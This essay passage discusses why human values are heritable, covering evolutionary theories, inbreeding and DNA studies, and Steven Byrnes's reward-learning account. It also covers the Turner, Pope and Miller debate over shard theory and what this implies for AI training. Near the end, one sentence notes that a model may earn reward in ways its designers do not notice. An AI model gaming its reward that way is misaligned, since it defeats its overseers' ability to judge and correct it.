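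The argument doesn't exclude the possibility that many small effects together tip a child's development toward one of two plans that everybody carries. DNA studies would not easily distinguish this from a gradual difference. A value might also need no special parts. If everybody already has the machinery for fear, comfort and obedience, a few variants that strengthen one of these could make a person more respectful of authority. This would fit the sensitivity reading rather than show that genes specify the value.

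### Noise, parasites and neutral variants

Tooby and Cosmides think most heritable personality differences are noise or side effects, and they attribute much of the noise to parasites. Bacteria and viruses go through huge numbers of generations in one human lifetime, so they can adapt closely to the proteins of the person they infect. They are less well adapted to that person's child if the child's proteins differ. Rare protein variants therefore give some protection, which they lose as they become common, so many variants persist in the population.

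They compare this with three houses built to the same floor plan in wood, brick and stone. The people inside would notice little difference, but termites that eat the wooden one can't eat the others. The brain is also made of these varied proteins, so the variation would produce small differences in mood, reflexes and talents as side effects. They liken the result to everybody starting with the same brain and then receiving 10,000 microscopic injuries in random places.

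A simpler explanation is that many variants don't affect reproduction and become common or rare by chance, a process called genetic drift. *Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection*, a review of genes that affect brain chemistry, supports this explanation by arguing that selection could not plausibly be maintaining all of the about eight million variants in the human genome whose less common form has a frequency above 5%.

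*The evolution of personality disorders*, a review of evolutionary proposals, rejects neutrality as an explanation for personality, because personality affects survival, mating and reproduction. This is a good reason to think that personality itself isn't neutral, but a trait can affect reproduction even when most of the variants behind it hardly do. Suppose that one standard deviation more fearfulness reduces a person's number of children by 1%, and that a certain variant increases fearfulness by 0.003 standard deviations. The variant then reduces the number of children by 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. In a population of 10,000 breeding adults, chance largely outweighs selection when the reduction is below about one in 20,000, so this variant would drift almost as if it were neutral.

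### Mutation balanced by selection

Mutation can also replace harmful variants as fast as selection removes them. *The evolution of personality disorders* estimates that each person is born with around 70 new mutations. About half of all human genes are involved in the nervous system, so mutations in many different genes can affect the mind.

We can work out how common a harmful variant will be. Let u be the chance that a normal copy of a gene mutates into the harmful form in one generation. Let s be the share of children that a person with two harmful copies loses, and h the fraction of this cost that falls on a person with only one. (This h has nothing to do with heritability.) While the variant is rare, nearly everybody who has it has one copy, so selection removes a fraction hs of the copies in each generation. If q is the variant's frequency, selection removes hs × q and mutation adds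 about u. The two balance when:

q ≈ u/(hs)

If u is 1 in 100,000, s is 0.02 and h is 0.5, then q is 0.00001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.001. About one person in 500 carries the variant, which is too few for it to explain much of the difference between people by itself. But if 10,000 genes each had such a variant, the average person would carry 10,000 × 2 × 0.001 = 20 of them, and about two-thirds of people would carry between 16 and 24. If each variant made people slightly more anxious, anxiety would be heritable even though selection acted against every variant.

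An important trait that depends on thousands of genes could keep a good deal of heritable variation, because it offers more targets for mutation. This weakens Tooby and Cosmides's claim that heritable diversity should be greatest where a trait matters least. The claim seems right for their examples, since people differ more in their beliefs about gods, or their taste in hats, than in their desire to keep breathing.

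### Selection that favours variety

Selection can also preserve differences when no variant is best in all circumstances, which biologists call balancing selection. In 2007 Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller argued that a balance between mutation and selection explains heritable differences in intelligence, while balancing selection better explains those in personality. Daniel Nettle had proposed in 2006 that personality traits persist because each has drawbacks as well as benefits. Fieder and Huber (2026) summarise his examples in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*. Extraversion may help people find mates but expose them to more danger, while neuroticism may make them vigilant but also stressed.

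Trade-offs alone don't preserve variation, though. If a middling level of fearfulness gave the best results, selection would favour people near the middle and gradually remove the variation. For selection to preserve it, the best level has to differ between places or periods, or depend on what other people are like. *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache*, a study of a people in Paraguay, argues that this kind of selection, called balancing selection, is most likely when environments vary too much for one type to do best everywhere but not so much that people do better by adjusting to their circumstances.

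This dependence on other people is called frequency dependence, and the standard example is a contest between people who fight and people who back down. Suppose the winner gets 2 points and the loser of a fight loses 5. Two fighters average (2 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1.5 each. A fighter who meets someone who backs down gets 2, and the other person gets 0. Two people who both back down average 1 each. If 40% of the population are fighters, fighters average 0.4 × (−1.5) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.6, and people who back down also average 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Fighters do better than people who back down when they are rarer than this and worse when they are more common, so the population settles at 40% fighters.

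But the same balance could arise without any genetic difference, if everybody fought 40% of the time. Tooby and Cosmides think it usually works better for people to respond to their circumstances than to be committed to one strategy from conception. They wrote in 1990 that they knew of no personality trait shown to be a frequency-dependent strategy. In *Out of the Armchair* (2007), Bates objected more broadly that Penke, Denissen and Miller argued from theory instead of data and overstated the constraints on evolution, when comparisons of DNA across species could reveal our evolutionary history directly.

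Some differences may be temporary because they come from helpful variants that are still spreading. *Specialised minds*, a paper on the evolution of psychopathology, includes this among its explanations. The ability of adults to digest milk, for example, became common only among peoples who kept dairy animals. Tooby and Cosmides expect such variants to make up only a small part of human genetic variation.

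### Universal rules with heritable inputs

A value could be heritable even if everybody had the same genes for the mechanism behind it. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that all people follow an inborn rule to be aggressive when aggression is likely to succeed. Strong people would win more often, so the rule would make them more aggressive. Because strength is heritable, aggressiveness would be heritable too. Tooby and Cosmides call this *reactive heritability*.

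Looks could work in the same way. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that a man who is less attractive than his wife might become jealous on weaker evidence than other men need. If all men shared this tendency, a twin study could find jealousy heritable because of genetic variants that affect faces.

This complicates the three readings of a heritable value. Everyone's genome would specify the same rule, but the rule would lead to different values in people with different bodies. As on the by-product reading, all the genetic differences would lie outside the mechanism that produces the value, but that mechanism would have evolved.

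Tooby and Cosmides cite a 1956 study in which 60% of juvenile delinquents were muscular and fewer than 5% were thin. Those figures fit their rule, but they would also fit if gangs recruited muscular boys or judges thought them more dangerous.

Later research dealt more directly with values. In 2013 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues, including Tooby and Cosmides, compared men's upper-body strength with their views on economic redistribution in Argentina, Denmark and the United States. Greater strength went with more support for redistribution among poorer men and more opposition among richer men. The researchers found no such pattern in women. Stronger men seemed to press their own interests harder, although strength doesn't help anyone win a vote on taxes. We would expect this pattern from a universal rule about conflict, but not from genes that specified an opinion on redistribution.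 But findings that depend on an effect reversing between two groups often fail to replicate, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this one.

Reactive heritability also seems too weak to explain most of a trait's heritability. In 2015 Haysom and colleagues tested it for extraversion with about 1,650 twins and siblings. Attractive people were somewhat more extraverted, but genetic differences in facial attractiveness accounted for less than 3% of the variation in extraversion. Similarly, if strength is 60% heritable and correlates at 0.20 with respect for authority because people react to their own strength, it contributes 0.20² × 0.60 = 0.024 to a heritability of 0.40. Explaining most of that heritability would take many such inputs, like health, height and intelligence.

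### What DNA and inbreeding show

These explanations predict different patterns in DNA and different effects of inbreeding. In these studies, inbreeding means having parents who are distantly related, often without knowing it.

| Explanation | Variants we would expect | Effect of inbreeding |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral drift | Many common variants with tiny effects | None |
| Mutation balanced by selection | Many rare, mildly harmful variants | Moves people toward the harmful end of the trait |
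| Balancing selection | Common variants, some perhaps with larger effects | None, unless having two different copies is itself an advantage |
| Reactive heritability | Variants that affect strength, looks or ability | Only through those traits |

Inbreeding matters because many harmful variants are recessive, meaning one copy does little damage. Selection removes these variants slowly, so they become more common. In the earlier calculation, a completely recessive variant would settle at a frequency of √(u/s), or about 0.022 instead of 0.001. Related parents are more likely to give a child two copies of the same variant, and the child then suffers its full effect.

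*Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality* (Verweij, Yang and colleagues, 2012) tested both predictions on four dimensions of personality in more than 8,000 people. Common genetic variants accounted for 7.2% of the variation on average, about a quarter of the roughly 30% that family studies attribute to genes. More inbred people also had less socially desirable scores on three of the four dimensions. For example, they were more inclined to avoid harm and less inclined to seek novelty. Verweij and her colleagues concluded that the results were consistent with a balance between mutation and selection.

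The inbreeding result is uncertain, because people with related parents may also differ from others in ancestry and social background. Verweij, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2014), in *The Association of Genotype-Based Inbreeding Coefficient*, found this problem in a study of about 5,400 people in northern Finland. Eight of 18 traits were linked to inbreeding in the expected direction, but only five still were after stricter controls for ancestry. More inbred people also reported fewer lifetime health problems, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They cite two earlier studies, of intelligence in Britain and of education in the Netherlands, that found significant links with inbreeding in opposite directions.

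Fieder and Huber repeated the personality test with about 7,800 people, most of them high-school graduates from Wisconsin or their siblings. More inbred people scored lower on openness. They also scored lower on agreeableness and conscientiousness, though less consistently. The link with neuroticism was not significant. All the effects were tiny. A person one standard deviation above average in inbreeding scored about 0.04 standard deviations lower on openness, so inbreeding accounted for less than 0.2% of the variance. Fieder and Huber suggest that low openness may once have helped people in places with more disease or conflict, which would be a form of balancing selection. This is possible, but their data don't test it, and the same result could easily fit either explanation.

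The DNA evidence also fits more than one explanation. Fieder and Huber cite an estimate that common variants account for 18% of the variation in personality, more than the 10% that Schwaba and colleagues give, and rare harmful variants are only one possible source of the remaining heritability. Wainschtein and colleagues' whole-genome study found that common variants mattered much more than rare ones on average across its 34 traits. The most likely explanation seems to be a mixture of many nearly neutral common variants and a smaller contribution from rare harmful ones. Balancing selection seems unlikely to maintain large differences, since studies of a million people should have found common variants with big effects.

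### From personality to values

Researchers have hardly tested any of this on values. If inbreeding affected conservatism only by lowering openness, the expected effect would be about 0.007 standard deviations, which is the 0.04 above multiplied by the 0.18 correlation between conservatism and low openness. Detecting an effect that small reliably would take DNA and political opinions from around 150,000 people.

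Results on personality may also not apply well to values, because couples match much more closely on values than on personality. This matching increases the genetic variation in values even without selection. Harmful recessive variants would produce non-additive genetic effects, and attitudes show fewer signs of such effects than personality does, though matching between couples could hide them.

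The evolutionary explanations can apply to attitudes about recent things, such as robots or capital gains tax, only through the older traits behind those attitudes, such as fearfulness or a liking for novelty. Selection could have acted directly on older values, such as loyalty to kin or fairness in sharing food, and so could have made them nearly universal.

### Values that everybody shares

Caring whether one's children live is among the values genes are most likely to specify, because parents who didn't care would have left few descendants. If researchers asked parents how much it mattered to them, nearly all would give the highest rating. Most of the variation would come from careless answers or from illness and hardship, so the heritability could be close to zero. If the researchers asked how much parents enjoyed playing with their children, the answers would vary more, and the heritability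 would probably be moderate. Someone who took heritability as a measure of how inborn a value is would wrongly conclude that genes matter more for enjoying play with one's children than for wanting them to survive.

Heritability could still be high for the small differences that remain. It is a ratio, so if parents' ratings of how much they value their children's survival had a variance of only 0.01, and genetic differences accounted for 0.004 of that, the heritability would be 0.40. This figure would describe slight differences among devoted parents but would not explain why nearly all parents are devoted.

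Low heritability is not evidence of genetic specification either, since native language has low heritability and is learned. A value that a whole society teaches could have the same low heritability as one that everyone's genome specifies. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as whether the value appears in societies that have had little contact with each other, whether it develops without teaching, and whether related species show something similar.

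Genetic differences can still help reveal a shared design. Tooby and Cosmides compare them to brain injuries, which show how a healthy brain works by disrupting it. Viding and colleagues found that callousness in some seven-year-olds was highly heritable, which suggests that most children have something that makes other people's distress matter to them.

Even a design that everyone shares may not contain the value itself. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that everybody has a mechanism for fearing snakes, but that it needs a cue, such as seeing other people afraid of them. Genetic differences then affect how strong the cue has to be. Love for one's children could depend on a similar mechanism that responds to holding and feeding a baby. A heritability estimate could not show whether people inherit the love or only the response that leads to it.

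## Inborn reward and learned values in the brain

If parents come to love a baby by holding and feeding it, their love is learned, but it depends on an inborn response. Steven Byrnes, whose essay on heritability supplied the examples of arms and native languages, thinks human values in general arise this way. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner, a system that comes to repeat thoughts and actions that led to reward. Genes build the reward function, which determines what is rewarding, and values form as a person learns from those rewards. If so, people could inherit differences that lead them to different values without inheriting the values themselves.

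### A brain that starts out mostly untrained

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the brain, by volume, exists only to run learning algorithms that start with no useful knowledge, like an artificial neural network whose connections have random strengths before training. This part includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, amygdala and hippocampus. The rest is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes lay out particular circuits. This is a stronger claim than that the brain is plastic, because an inborn circuit with one adjustable setting is also plastic but does most of its job before it has learned anything.

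*Social drives 1*, an essay Byrnes published in 2025, distinguishes between rewards, innate drives and desires. A reward is a signal inside the brain. A hungry mouse's brain produces reward signals when the mouse eats cheese, but the cheese itself is not a reward. An innate drive is a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that triggers these signals, and Byrnes thinks humans probably have dozens of them. A desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good for its own sake. Byrnes gives world peace and a nap as examples. A desire fades if it stops predicting reward, so a boy who loves choir practice because the choirmaster praises him may lose interest if a new choirmaster doesn't.

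One argument for this picture is that the genome is too small to specify each connection in an adult brain individually. It has about 3 billion letters, which can carry at most 6 billion bits. Jacob Cannell, who proposed in 2015 that the brain is a "universal learning machine", estimates that the connections in the cortex and cerebellum can store about 10¹⁵ bits, more than 100,000 times as much.

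But genes can build a large structure from a short recipe, which is how they make a spine without listing its cells. Describing a few hundred special circuits would also take only a tiny fraction of the genome's letters. The argument shows that most adult knowledge must come from experience, but not that all values do.

People who are blind from birth provide more direct evidence. Regions of their cortex that would normally process vision take on other functions, so what a region comes to represent depends heavily on the input it receives. This is also compatible with inborn circuits elsewhere in the brain.

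### Turner's argument about learned concepts

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that genes cannot directly attach fear or reward to most of the ideas people care about. His main example was death. Small children have no idea of death, and the idea adults learn depends on particular connections in the cortex. Nothing fixes in advance which neurons will take part, yet genes would have to build a circuit that responds to those neurons to make thoughts of death directly frightening.

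Turner reached this conclusion by thinking about artificial networks. Engineers who wanted an AI to value trees could not know, before training it, which parts of the network would represent a tree. He thinks genes similarly cannot specify in advance which parts of the brain will represent thoughts about gaining power, cheating on a partner, family members or other people's status.

Genes fix where nerves from the eyes, ears and skin arrive in the brain. So genes could build a crude detector for babyish faces, connect it to the nerves from the eye, and have it trigger reward.

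Turner presents the argument as a trilemma, in which at least one of three claims must be true:

- Genes do locate learned concepts, by a method that AI designers could copy.
- Genes do locate them, but by a method that designers could not copy.
- Genes cannot directly respond to the vast majority of interesting thoughts.

He favours the third. He first gave a 4% chance that genes directly access several interesting mental events, and raised it to 8% after talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. He then lowered it to 3%, partly because of a dispute about instinct from the 1950s. Konrad Lorenz had called a chick's pecking innate. Daniel Lehrman replied that the pecking could be traced to movements the chick made inside the egg, and that calling it innate only stopped people from asking how it developed.

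Even if Turner is right, genes may still specify values in a broader sense. If every healthy chick makes those movements in the egg, pecking will develop in every healthy chick, in any environment that allows normal growth. Fear of death could be similarly reliable without a dedicated circuit. Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner on these questions, points out that death is obviously bad for anyone who wants anything else. He would also hate to have his arm turn into a balloon animal, though evolution didn't prepare people for that.

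So even a learned value can be one that nearly everyone is bound to acquire. Turner's argument implies that genes can produce such a value only in certain ways, and that they are unlikely to give people different opinions on the death penalty by specifying those opinions directly.

### How genes might reach a learned concept

Cannell thinks evolution got around the obstacle by using rough detectors to train better ones. A chick begins to follow its mother soon after hatching. An old part of its brain only has to detect a large, nearby, moving object. This is nearly always a parent, so newer parts of the brain learn what the parent looks like in detail, and the chick then follows only that bird. But if the first such object is a person or a glider, the chick may follow that instead. Cannell suggests that attraction, jealousy and empathy become attached to learned concepts in a similar way.

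Turner accepts that imprinting works like this but doesn't count it as an exception, because the first detector responds to something the chick sees. He asks what rough detector could pick out being cheated, which has no typical look or sound.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) describes how the brain might learn from a rough inborn detector. Suppose genes build a brainstem detector for small things that skitter. It will respond to harmless centipedes and miss a spider that sits still. When a spider does trigger it, the person feels a jolt of alarm and their attention jumps to the spider. A second system, mostly in the amygdala and nearby regions, learns which thoughts go with the jolt. Without the shift of attention, someone who had been daydreaming about Taylor Swift might learn to be alarmed by her.

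After some learning, the idea of a spider is enough to cause alarm, for example when a friend mentions one under the bed. *Social drives 1* explains why the idea must also trigger real reward signals, including negative ones. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people would learn to solve the problem by closing their eyes. In this account, a genetic variant that strengthened the alarm would make people more afraid of the idea of spiders, although no gene refers to that idea.

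Other critics of Turner point out that animals regulated hunger and avoided danger long before any of them had a cortex. The cortex learns to predict signals from these older systems, so genes can set a goal such as not being hungry and leave the brain to learn that bread helps. For the same reason, thinking about an armed stranger can cause the bodily changes of fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, but he saw no evidence that it gives genes access to abstract ideas, and he didn't see how it would help genes produce love of one's family.

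Genes might also use examples to pick out a concept. They could encode the equivalent of a few compressed pictures of trees, and later connect reward to whichever neurons respond most strongly to those pictures. For death, the examples might be what follows severe illness, what resembles dreamless sleep, and what leaves a dangerous animal harmless. The examples would only have to distinguish the right concept from the others in a person's brain, so it wouldn't matter much if that person believed in ghosts.

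Pope doubts that this would work for abstract ideas. Cultures understand death in different ways, and adults often have to tell children that it isn't a long sleep or a journey. If children had an inborn aversion that took effect once they formed the right concept of death, he would expect them to dislike death as soon as they understood it. That is a reasonable test, but parents usually explain death in sad circumstances, so it would be hard to tell an inborn aversion from one the child learned during the explanation.

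Some of the disagreement is about words. Ngo remarked that what one person calls a roundabout method, another might call direct specification. Turner's 3% seems reasonable for circuits that recognise an abstract idea without any training, but much too low for inborn detectors that usually become linked to the right idea. He accepts many of those detectors but describes them differently.

Both sides need the early environment to supply the right object, as the chick that follows a glider shows. Strange upbringings can therefore help test whether genes fix a value completely. If they do, the value would attach to its proper object even in a strange upbringing. If an inborn detector is instead trained on the wrong things, it should attach a normal feeling to an abnormal object.

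### Miller's case against shard theory

Pope and Turner developed their ideas into *shard theory*, according to which human values consist of many learned influences on decisions, called shards, each active in certain situations. For example, a shard formed by years of shared meals may draw a man to his grandmother's house on a Sunday but have no effect on how he votes. They propose that "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry" shapes the shards, and they assume that most brain circuits start with largely random connections.

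Geoffrey Miller, the evolutionary psychologist who had argued for balancing selection in personality, criticised the theory in October 2022. His argument from behaviour genetics has three premises:

1. Human values that differ between people, and that researchers can measure reliably, are moderately heritable.
2. The heritability of behavioural traits often rises with age. If genes only set up a simple reward system before birth, it should fall as experience accumulates.
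3. The structure of the cortex is heritable, so the cortex doesn't start out random.

He concluded that values cannot be built from a few crude rewards and that shard theory comes too close to the old idea of the mind as a blank slate.

The first premise is broadly true, but it counts against shard theory only if everybody has the same reward function. Miller thought the theory assumed this. Byrnes replied that people inherit different reward functions, which is why he finds twin studies convincing and still believes in learning from scratch. Miller's own account of personality seems to support Byrnes, because it describes extraverts as finding company more rewarding and open people as finding new experiences more rewarding, which are inherited differences in reward.

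Turner pointed to another route through what he calls learning hyperparameters, the settings that control how a system learns. Mathematical skill is heritable, but our ancestors did no algebra, so genes are unlikely to encode it. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain regions of the cortex learn, or how their connections are arranged at the start. He expects the heritability of human biases to have similar explanations.

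Pope's rough expectation was that genes explain about half of the variance in a given trait, including values. He said shard theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. This protects the theory from Miller's first premise, but it also means that heritability estimates don't support the theory, since it fits nearly any of them.

Miller's second premise holds for some traits. He cites a review that put the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. The evidence for values is mixed, as the studies of twins leaving home showed. Even where heritability rises with age, the rise fits Byrnes's view at least as well as Miller's.

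Byrnes argues in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that people keep learning all their lives. As they change jobs, move and fall in love, they try many ways of living and keep the ones that suit their own reward functions. He gave Miller the example of Alice, whose inborn rewards would make her sympathetic to authoritarian ideas but who never hears any as a child. She will not be an authoritarian child, but she may become an authoritarian adult once she hears the arguments. He says he doesn't know what kind of reward function would make someone sympathetic to such ideas.

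The reward function can also change as the body matures, for example when sex drive increases at puberty. Genes could therefore have effects on values that appear only later in life.

Byrnes also explains why parents might have little lasting influence. A child who enjoys a defiant thought is rewarded at once, every time, perhaps 3,000 times a day. Parents may praise obedience a few times a day, but they can't see what the child is thinking, and their praise may have no effect or even annoy the child. The figures are only illustrative, but the child's own reward does come sooner and match the child's thoughts more accurately than praise.

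Still, this account fits personality better than values, since adoptive parents seem to influence their children's political attitudes well into adulthood. Byrnes allows that some early learning lasts, such as regional accents and certain phobias, and political loyalties may be another example. These loyalties may also last because people keep living among others who share them, and so would keep being rewarded for them.

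The third premise is true, but "random" has a narrower meaning in the theory than Miller gave it. Miller cited brain-imaging studies in which genes influenced the connections between 39 regions of the cortex, and others in which they influenced the insulation around nerve fibres. Byrnes replied that the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly or entirely inborn, and that only the fine local connections start out random. He compared the cortex to an image-recognition network, whose designers decide which layers connect to which before training. The untrained network can learn patterns among neighbouring pixels, but can't recognise anything yet. On the podcast AXRP, Pope similarly said that genes give the cortex a structure that carries little information about behaviour.

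This answers Miller on whether genes store opinions in the cortex. But inherited wiring could still affect values, without changing what a person finds rewarding, by making some patterns easier to learn than others. For example, someone who reads faces easily may learn more from social life than someone who finds faces confusing, even if both enjoy company equally.

Miller also thought that Turner had misunderstood evolution. He wrote that genes build slightly different versions of an organ and selection keeps the better ones, so genes never need to find a finished organ and work backwards from it. He added that Turner's argument, if it worked, would also prove that genes cannot build a heart. Pope answered that the argument concerns how an inborn circuit can connect to something learned. Development determines where a heart forms, but the location of a learned idea depends on the person's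 experience.

The reply works for hearts but doesn't refute Miller's wider point. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators coming from behind, so evolution can protect an animal from death without giving it any idea of death. Turner agreed, and asked how anyone would notice the cases where evolution had failed to provide such protection. He imagined frogs that learn to expect danger from a certain underwater current with no distinctive look or feel. Evolution might never have made frogs dislike the current, and biologists studying everything else that frogs do well wouldn't notice that the dislike was missing.

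Miller's strongest objection is to the words "few" and "crude". Byrnes said he wouldn't have called the reward circuitry crude. He guessed that describing it might take thousands of lines of computer code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, discusses Byrnes's work and a 2016 proposal by the essay's author that evolution built many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. A rich set of inborn rewards leaves much more room for heritable differences than a simple liking for sugar and dislike of pain.

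### A learner with one inherited setting

A small model shows how inherited reward can produce a heritable attitude that isn't itself inherited. Suppose the reward from any activity is:

reward = w × novelty + (1 − w) × safety

Novelty and safety are each scored 0 or 1, and w is an inherited number, 0.8 for half the population and 0.2 for the other half. In one country, the church is old and safe, and a revolutionary party is new and risky. In another, the party has governed for generations, and the church is new and risky.

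People start with no view of either. Each time they attend a meeting, their estimate of how rewarding it is moves a tenth of the way toward the reward they just received. After 20 meetings of each kind in the first country, someone with w = 0.8 values the party at about 0.70 and the church at about 0.18. The estimates eventually settle at the true rewards:

| Country | w | Church | Party | Preference for the party |
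|---|---|---|---|---|
| The church is old, the party is new | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| The church is old, the party is new | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| The party is old, the church is new | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| The party is old, the church is new | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |

In each country, half the people have a preference of +0.6 and half have −0.6, which gives a variance of 0.36. If everything else that affects the preference adds a variance of 0.54, the heritability is 0.36 ÷ 0.90 = 0.40 in both countries, although the same genes lead people to revolution in one and to church in the other.

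Identical twins who grew up in the same country, with nothing else but their genes in common, would correlate at 0.40 in this preference. If one twin grew up in each country, the correlation would be −0.40. If genes specified a liking for the party, the correlation would be +0.40 in both cases.

In the model, heritability could also rise when people leave home. Suppose children in the first country attend only the church, and their estimate for the party stays at 0. Their preferences for the party are then −0.2 and −0.8, which have a variance of 0.09, so the heritability is 0.09 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.14. Once they have left home and tried both, the heritability rises to 0.40, although their DNA and what they find rewarding have not changed.

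If Byrnes is right, genetic differences should appear early in attitudes to things children know well, such as being told what to do. This may be why genes seemed to influence German teenagers' authoritarianism but not American teenagers' political opinions.

The model doesn't account for novelty wearing off. A new party stops being new after enough meetings, so people with w = 0.8 would get bored with it unless it kept changing. The model also leaves out the many other rewards that real people respond to besides novelty and safety. Other people's reactions are among the most powerful of these.

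### Rewards that come from other people

Byrnes's recent work is mostly about social rewards. *Social drives 1* describes *Sympathy Reward*, which makes it pleasant when friends and admired people seem happy and unpleasant when they seem to suffer. *Social drives 2*, also from 2025, describes *Approval Reward*, which makes it pleasant when those people seem to think well of us and unpleasant when they seem to think badly of us. He thinks that imagining their reactions brings a weaker version of the reward, and that people may do this thousands of times a day.

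Approval Reward works much like the toy model, with the local culture supplying the values. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire walkers and look down on readers, they will probably see walking as what they really want and reading as a bad habit. If their friends admire readers instead, the reverse is likely. People with a strong Approval Reward might therefore hold local values more firmly than others, whatever those values are. The same genetic variants could be associated with honesty in one group and ruthlessness in another.

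Strong sympathy can lead to opposite behaviour even within one culture. Someone who is very distressed to see a friend in pain can help the friend, or look away and think about something else. Both bring relief, and Byrnes thinks both are common. A heritable difference in sympathy would then be a poor predictor of whether a person works in a hospital or avoids hospitals. This may be one reason measures of empathy are so weakly linked to political opinion.

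Weak social rewards might have more predictable effects. In a comment on *6 Reasons Why “Alignment-Is-Hard” Discourse Seems Alien*, Byrnes attributes sociopathy largely to very weak Approval and Sympathy Reward. This fits the high heritability of callousness in seven-year-olds, because in any culture a child who feels little when others are hurt has less basis for learning to care about them.

All of this is still a hypothesis. Byrnes suggests that one circuit, running through the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces both kinds of reward. It would include two groups of neurons that suppress each other, one active toward friends and the other toward enemies. He bases this on a known pair of neuron groups that work the same way for hunger and fullness, but says nobody has yet found the social pair. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he calls his general picture of the brain "rock-solid"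 and his particular social circuits speculative. The 2026 preprint version of the work still presents the solution as a sketch.

### Telling inherited reward from inherited content

Byrnes says he prefers to explain differences in adult personality by the strength of people's innate drives, mostly because of the heritability evidence. That evidence counts against explanations based on parenting. But it can't show that drives are the reason, because inborn differences in how people learn, or in their opinions, could produce the same twin correlations.

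Comparing the effects of the same DNA variants across countries would still be the best way to separate rewards from opinions. But if the effects reversed, as in the two-country model, that would not show whether the variants changed reward or learning. Someone who understands unfamiliar ideas quickly might prefer the newer option in both countries without finding novelty more rewarding than other people do.

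Another test is to look at changes within a person's life. If values depend on a reward function throughout life, a lasting change in that function should slowly change the values. For example, if a treatment permanently made a fearful woman much calmer, her liking for strict policing should weaken over the following years, as police patrols stop bringing her relief. If her genes had specified the liking itself, there would be no particular reason for it to change.

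The closest existing evidence is Hatemi and Verhulst's finding that changes in adults' personality hardly predicted changes in their politics. A weak link is not surprising, because personality questionnaires measure what people find rewarding only indirectly and most of the changes were probably small. But the finding does suggest that political values, once formed, depend less on continuing reward than Byrnes's account of lifelong learning implies. A much better test would be a trial of a treatment with large effects on fear or sociability that also asked participants about their values over several years.

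Neuroscientists could also look for the drives directly. Byrnes suggests starting with an inborn detector for other members of the species, such as one that responds to faces, then tracing where its signals go and studying each target. If researchers found the neurons that produce Sympathy Reward in animals, they could strengthen or weaken them and see what the animals learned to care about. They could then check whether genetic variants linked to human sympathy act on the same kind of cell. If the variants mainly affected how the cortex learns, that would instead support Turner's suggestion about inherited learning settings.

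## What human heritability can and cannot tell designers of AI

Byrnes, Turner and Pope study the brain partly because they want to make AI safe. On the podcast AXRP, Pope says that people who want AI to respect human values should know what those values are and how they arise. He also thinks the best way to give an AI such values is to let them form, as far as possible, by the same process that forms ours. That view depends on how much of the human evidence applies to machines.

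### From twins to training

Byrnes claims that inherited differences in reward are a major reason why adults' preferences are heritable. If he is right, two learners with slightly different rewards can end up with lastingly different values, although nobody wrote either value into them. Twin studies don't single out reward as the cause, but the toy learner with one inherited setting shows that this explanation is mathematically possible. Designers should therefore expect that a small change to an AI's reward may have lasting effects on its values.

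Heritability doesn't show that designers must write human values into an AI by hand. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes recalls being told that since personality is heritable, it obviously can't come from learning under a reward. But an outcome can be heritable without having its own entry in the genome, and divorce is an example. Miller's objection to a few crude rewards doesn't require hand-coding either, since designers could answer it with a richer reward. A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay adds that genes do influence some actions directly, most clearly reflexes, so hand-coding may still be useful.

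The opposite mistake is to assume that a well-chosen reward will reliably produce the intended value. Pope makes a similar claim, but about behaviour. He says that designers who can express a behaviour in a loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training) can usually get that behaviour with enough scale and training. He also says that the goal of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, is not to minimise its prediction error, even though its training minimised that error. Byrnes thinks programmers would eventually get the AI they wanted if they could read its innermost thoughts perfectly and reward it whenever its plans matched theirs, but he calls such skill magical.

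The human evidence gives no reason to be more optimistic than Byrnes. In the two-country model, the same reward function leads people to the church in one country and to the party in the other. Designers who knew a learner's reward function exactly would still need to know what it was going to experience to predict its values.

### Where brains and AI training differ

Parents control few of a child's rewards, whereas AI designers write the reward themselves, can apply it to every answer, and can replace it the next day. Like parents, though, they usually judge a learner by what it does, and a model may have earned the reward in a way they didn't notice.

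Heritability is undefined among copies of one AI model. The copies have identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Their answers to a question may differ because the software picks words partly at random, but if researchers average enough answers, every copy gets the same score. Heritability is the variance associated with inherited differences divided by the total variance, and here both are zero.

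It is also unclear what in AI corresponds to the genome. On Byrnes's and Turner's accounts, genes supply the reward function, the large-scale wiring and the learning settings, all of which designers choose for an AI. The earlier model that a new model is trained from has already learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it is more like an adult starting a new job than a newborn, even though researchers often say that the new model "inherits" traits from it.

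That text is probably the most important difference. Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of writing. They then *fine-tune* it with examples of good answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, or rewards. Pope sees a close parallel with the brain, which he thinks learns mostly by predicting sensory input, while reward steers the result. He grants that people receive reward throughout life, whereas developers mostly add it at the end. But human writing is full of opinions, so a language model has leanings before anybody rewards it.

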